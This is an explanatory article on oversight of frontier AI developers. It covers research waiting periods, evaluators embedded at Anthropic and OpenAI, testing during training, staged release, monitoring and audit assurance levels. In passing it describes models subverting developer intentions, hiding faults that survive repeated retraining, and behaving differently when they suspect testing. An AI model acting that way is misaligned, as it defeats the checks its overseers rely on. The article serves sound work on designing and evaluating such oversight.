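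The AI Futures Project has discussed a much longer wait that would apply only to AI research. Under its rule, which annawang quotes, companies could use a model for this research only if it had been trained at least nine months earlier. They could still use a new model for accounting, or sell it to customers on the first day. The rule is mainly meant to slow the development of more powerful models. Testers would gain several months in which the newest model wasn't helping to build its successor, but the rule doesn't require any tests, so they might have no access to the model during that time.

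Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is a compromise between the two. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that a qualified agency could lengthen the wait and that safety work would be exempt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself, which may grow. Brinton would instead let companies use only publicly released models for internal research. This would let outsiders study every model used for that research, but it would encourage companies to hurry their releases.

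The last column of the table shows roughly how far behind the newest model a company's researchers would be if models keep gaining 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index.

| Rule | Wait | What staff can't do during the wait | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment | 14 days | Research to make future models more capable | 0.5 |
| annawang | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 | Anything except safety testing and further training | 0.4 to 3.5 |
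| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days | Research to make future models more capable | 2.3 to 3.5 |
| Nine-month rule | About 270 days | All AI research | 10.5 |
| Brinton | Until public release | Internal research | Depends on the release date |

Critics have mostly objected that the shorter waits would slow AI too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes for the sake of argument that Anthropic needs six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level, in which case the waits would total only 84 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's mathematical model of AI progress and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers carry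 on during the wait with the previous model, which is almost as good. Lifland got similar results but also used the AI Futures Project's modelling, so the two estimates aren't independent.

Waiting two weeks could give testers ten business days with a model before researchers use it to develop its successor, and the company gives up little if the wait lowers researchers' capability by only half a point. But Anthropic's commitment, as Häggström quotes it, only restricts what staff do with the model during those days and doesn't require anyone to test it. Tech Trenches adds that the company decides what counts as exempt safety work.

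### Evaluators inside the company

An outside evaluator embedded at Anthropic could check whether staff kept to the 14 days. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to host such evaluators and give them roughly the same access as employees.

Anthropic's first choice, in mid-September, was the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture also has a business arrangement to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies, and NPR found that both firms' press releases didn't address the possible conflict of interest. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. It also announced that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access and that SecureBio was working with Anthropic as an evaluator.

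METR's study of Anthropic's research is the best indication so far of what a long stay can achieve. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described it as separate from the embedded programme, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but the work was similar. METR was at the company from 12 August to 29 October, almost three times as long as it had spent with GPT-5. It interviewed staff and saw results from unreleased models, as well as data on training and computing power, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

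METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though this estimate was also very uncertain. Testing a single model through an API could not have produced these estimates. The length of the stay also mattered, because METR's understanding of what might slow future progress changed several times. After one week, METR might have published a view that it later dropped, and it still wasn't confident in its understanding at the end.

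The public can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could freely state its main conclusions. McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies speed up. That may be true, but the cuts mean readers have to rely on METR's judgment as well as Anthropic's honesty.

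OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Goodfire will study models' internal workings and help monitor training runs. Apollo, which had only three days to test GPT-6 Astra, is sending a team of six for four months. The team will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developer's intentions, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Testing before launch can answer only some of these questions, because the records of training and internal use stay inside the company.

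In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that the arrangement falls short of what Sam Altman promised because each group gets the access its project needs instead of an employee's general access. OpenAI can remove confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, but it can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

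Evaluators embedded at an AI developer could avoid much of the waiting that uses up a short access window, such as waiting for a checkpoint or for answers about training. They can't replace specialists who run laboratory trials or government staff who know classified information, and they can't stop a launch unless someone gives them that power.

### Tests during training

Tests during training can find faults while they are still easy to fix. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a plan in which staff look for signs of bad goals throughout fine-tuning, partly by examining the model's internal workings. If they find any, they try to identify the cause, return to a checkpoint saved before the problem appeared, and train again. They repeat this until the model appears well aligned, or change plans if they keep failing in the same way.

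A company that keeps retraining a model until it passes the tests may end up with one that passes but is still faulty. Suppose every attempt produces a model with the same hidden fault, and the tests catch it 90% of the time. The chance that a faulty model passes within ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The company can reduce this risk by reserving some tests that it never uses to decide whether to retrain. It could also give those tests to outside evaluators, who have less reason to want the model to pass.

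Testing during training can replace some of the work before launch, especially the slow search for the causes of problems. The final model still needs testing, because later training can change its behaviour and its safeguards may be unfinished when the earlier tests are run.

### Staged release and monitoring

A model has less reason to suspect that it is being tested when it is in real use, so Joey KL, writing on LessWrong, suggests gradual deployment as a further safety check. Companies already use models internally and sometimes give outsiders early access, but he thinks they don't use these practices systematically to judge safety.

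A staged release can also provide far more cases than a test. If 1,000 selected users each give a model 20 tasks a day for two weeks, the company collects 280,000 tasks. If monitoring would catch every instance of a given behaviour and finds none, the company can be 95% confident that the behaviour occurs less than about once in 93,000 similar tasks. An evaluator with a rate limit could not run that many. But selected users may not behave like the public, and few of them will try to build weapons, so the company still needs red teaming to test its safeguards.

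In a staged release, some of the people who find a model's faults can also be hurt by them. This is acceptable for a fault that wastes an hour of someone's time, but not for one that damages a hospital's network. A developer therefore has to look for the most severe dangers before the first stage. It should also decide in advance which findings would stop the next stage, because a model is harder to withdraw once customers depend on it.

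Monitoring after release continues the search for problems across millions of users. Under Anthropic's plan, it is a second layer of protection for both internal research and outside use. It can reveal new ways around the safeguards and behaviour too rare to show up in any test. A developer that hosts the model can often respond within hours by switching off an account or adding a filter. But monitoring finds some harm only after it has happened, and a company can't retrieve weights that thieves have already copied.

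### How much an audit can assure

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) combines many of these checks in a single scheme. Auditors would examine the whole company, including internal use, security and how it makes safety decisions. The scheme has four levels of assurance. The lowest involves limited audits that rely heavily on information from the company, and the highest requires verification strong enough to rule out serious company deception.

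| Level | What it offers | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with more reliance on the company's information | Recommended starting point for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a broader view of its risks | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Greater assurance than AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
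| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out material deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, such as access to internal data and staff, but covered mainly one question. Apollo's project at OpenAI could come closer to AAL-2, depending on how much Apollo has to accept without checking. Several of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could gain work from such audits. They also have more experience than most people with what companies withhold.

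A higher level requires more access as well as more time. An auditor who spends a year reading documents the company selected still can't rule out that it left others out. Depending on the level, auditors may need the company's computing records, access to the models' internal workings and private interviews with staff. Some of the technology for the top two levels doesn't exist yet, so companies couldn't comply with a law that required AAL-4 today.

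Even a thorough audit can be out of date within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to expire automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would periodically examine in depth the things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture. They would review major releases and serious incidents as they happened, and use automated monitoring for things that change daily. Anthropic released new versions of Mythos and Fable eleven days after METR's study ended, which would have triggered another review under this scheme.
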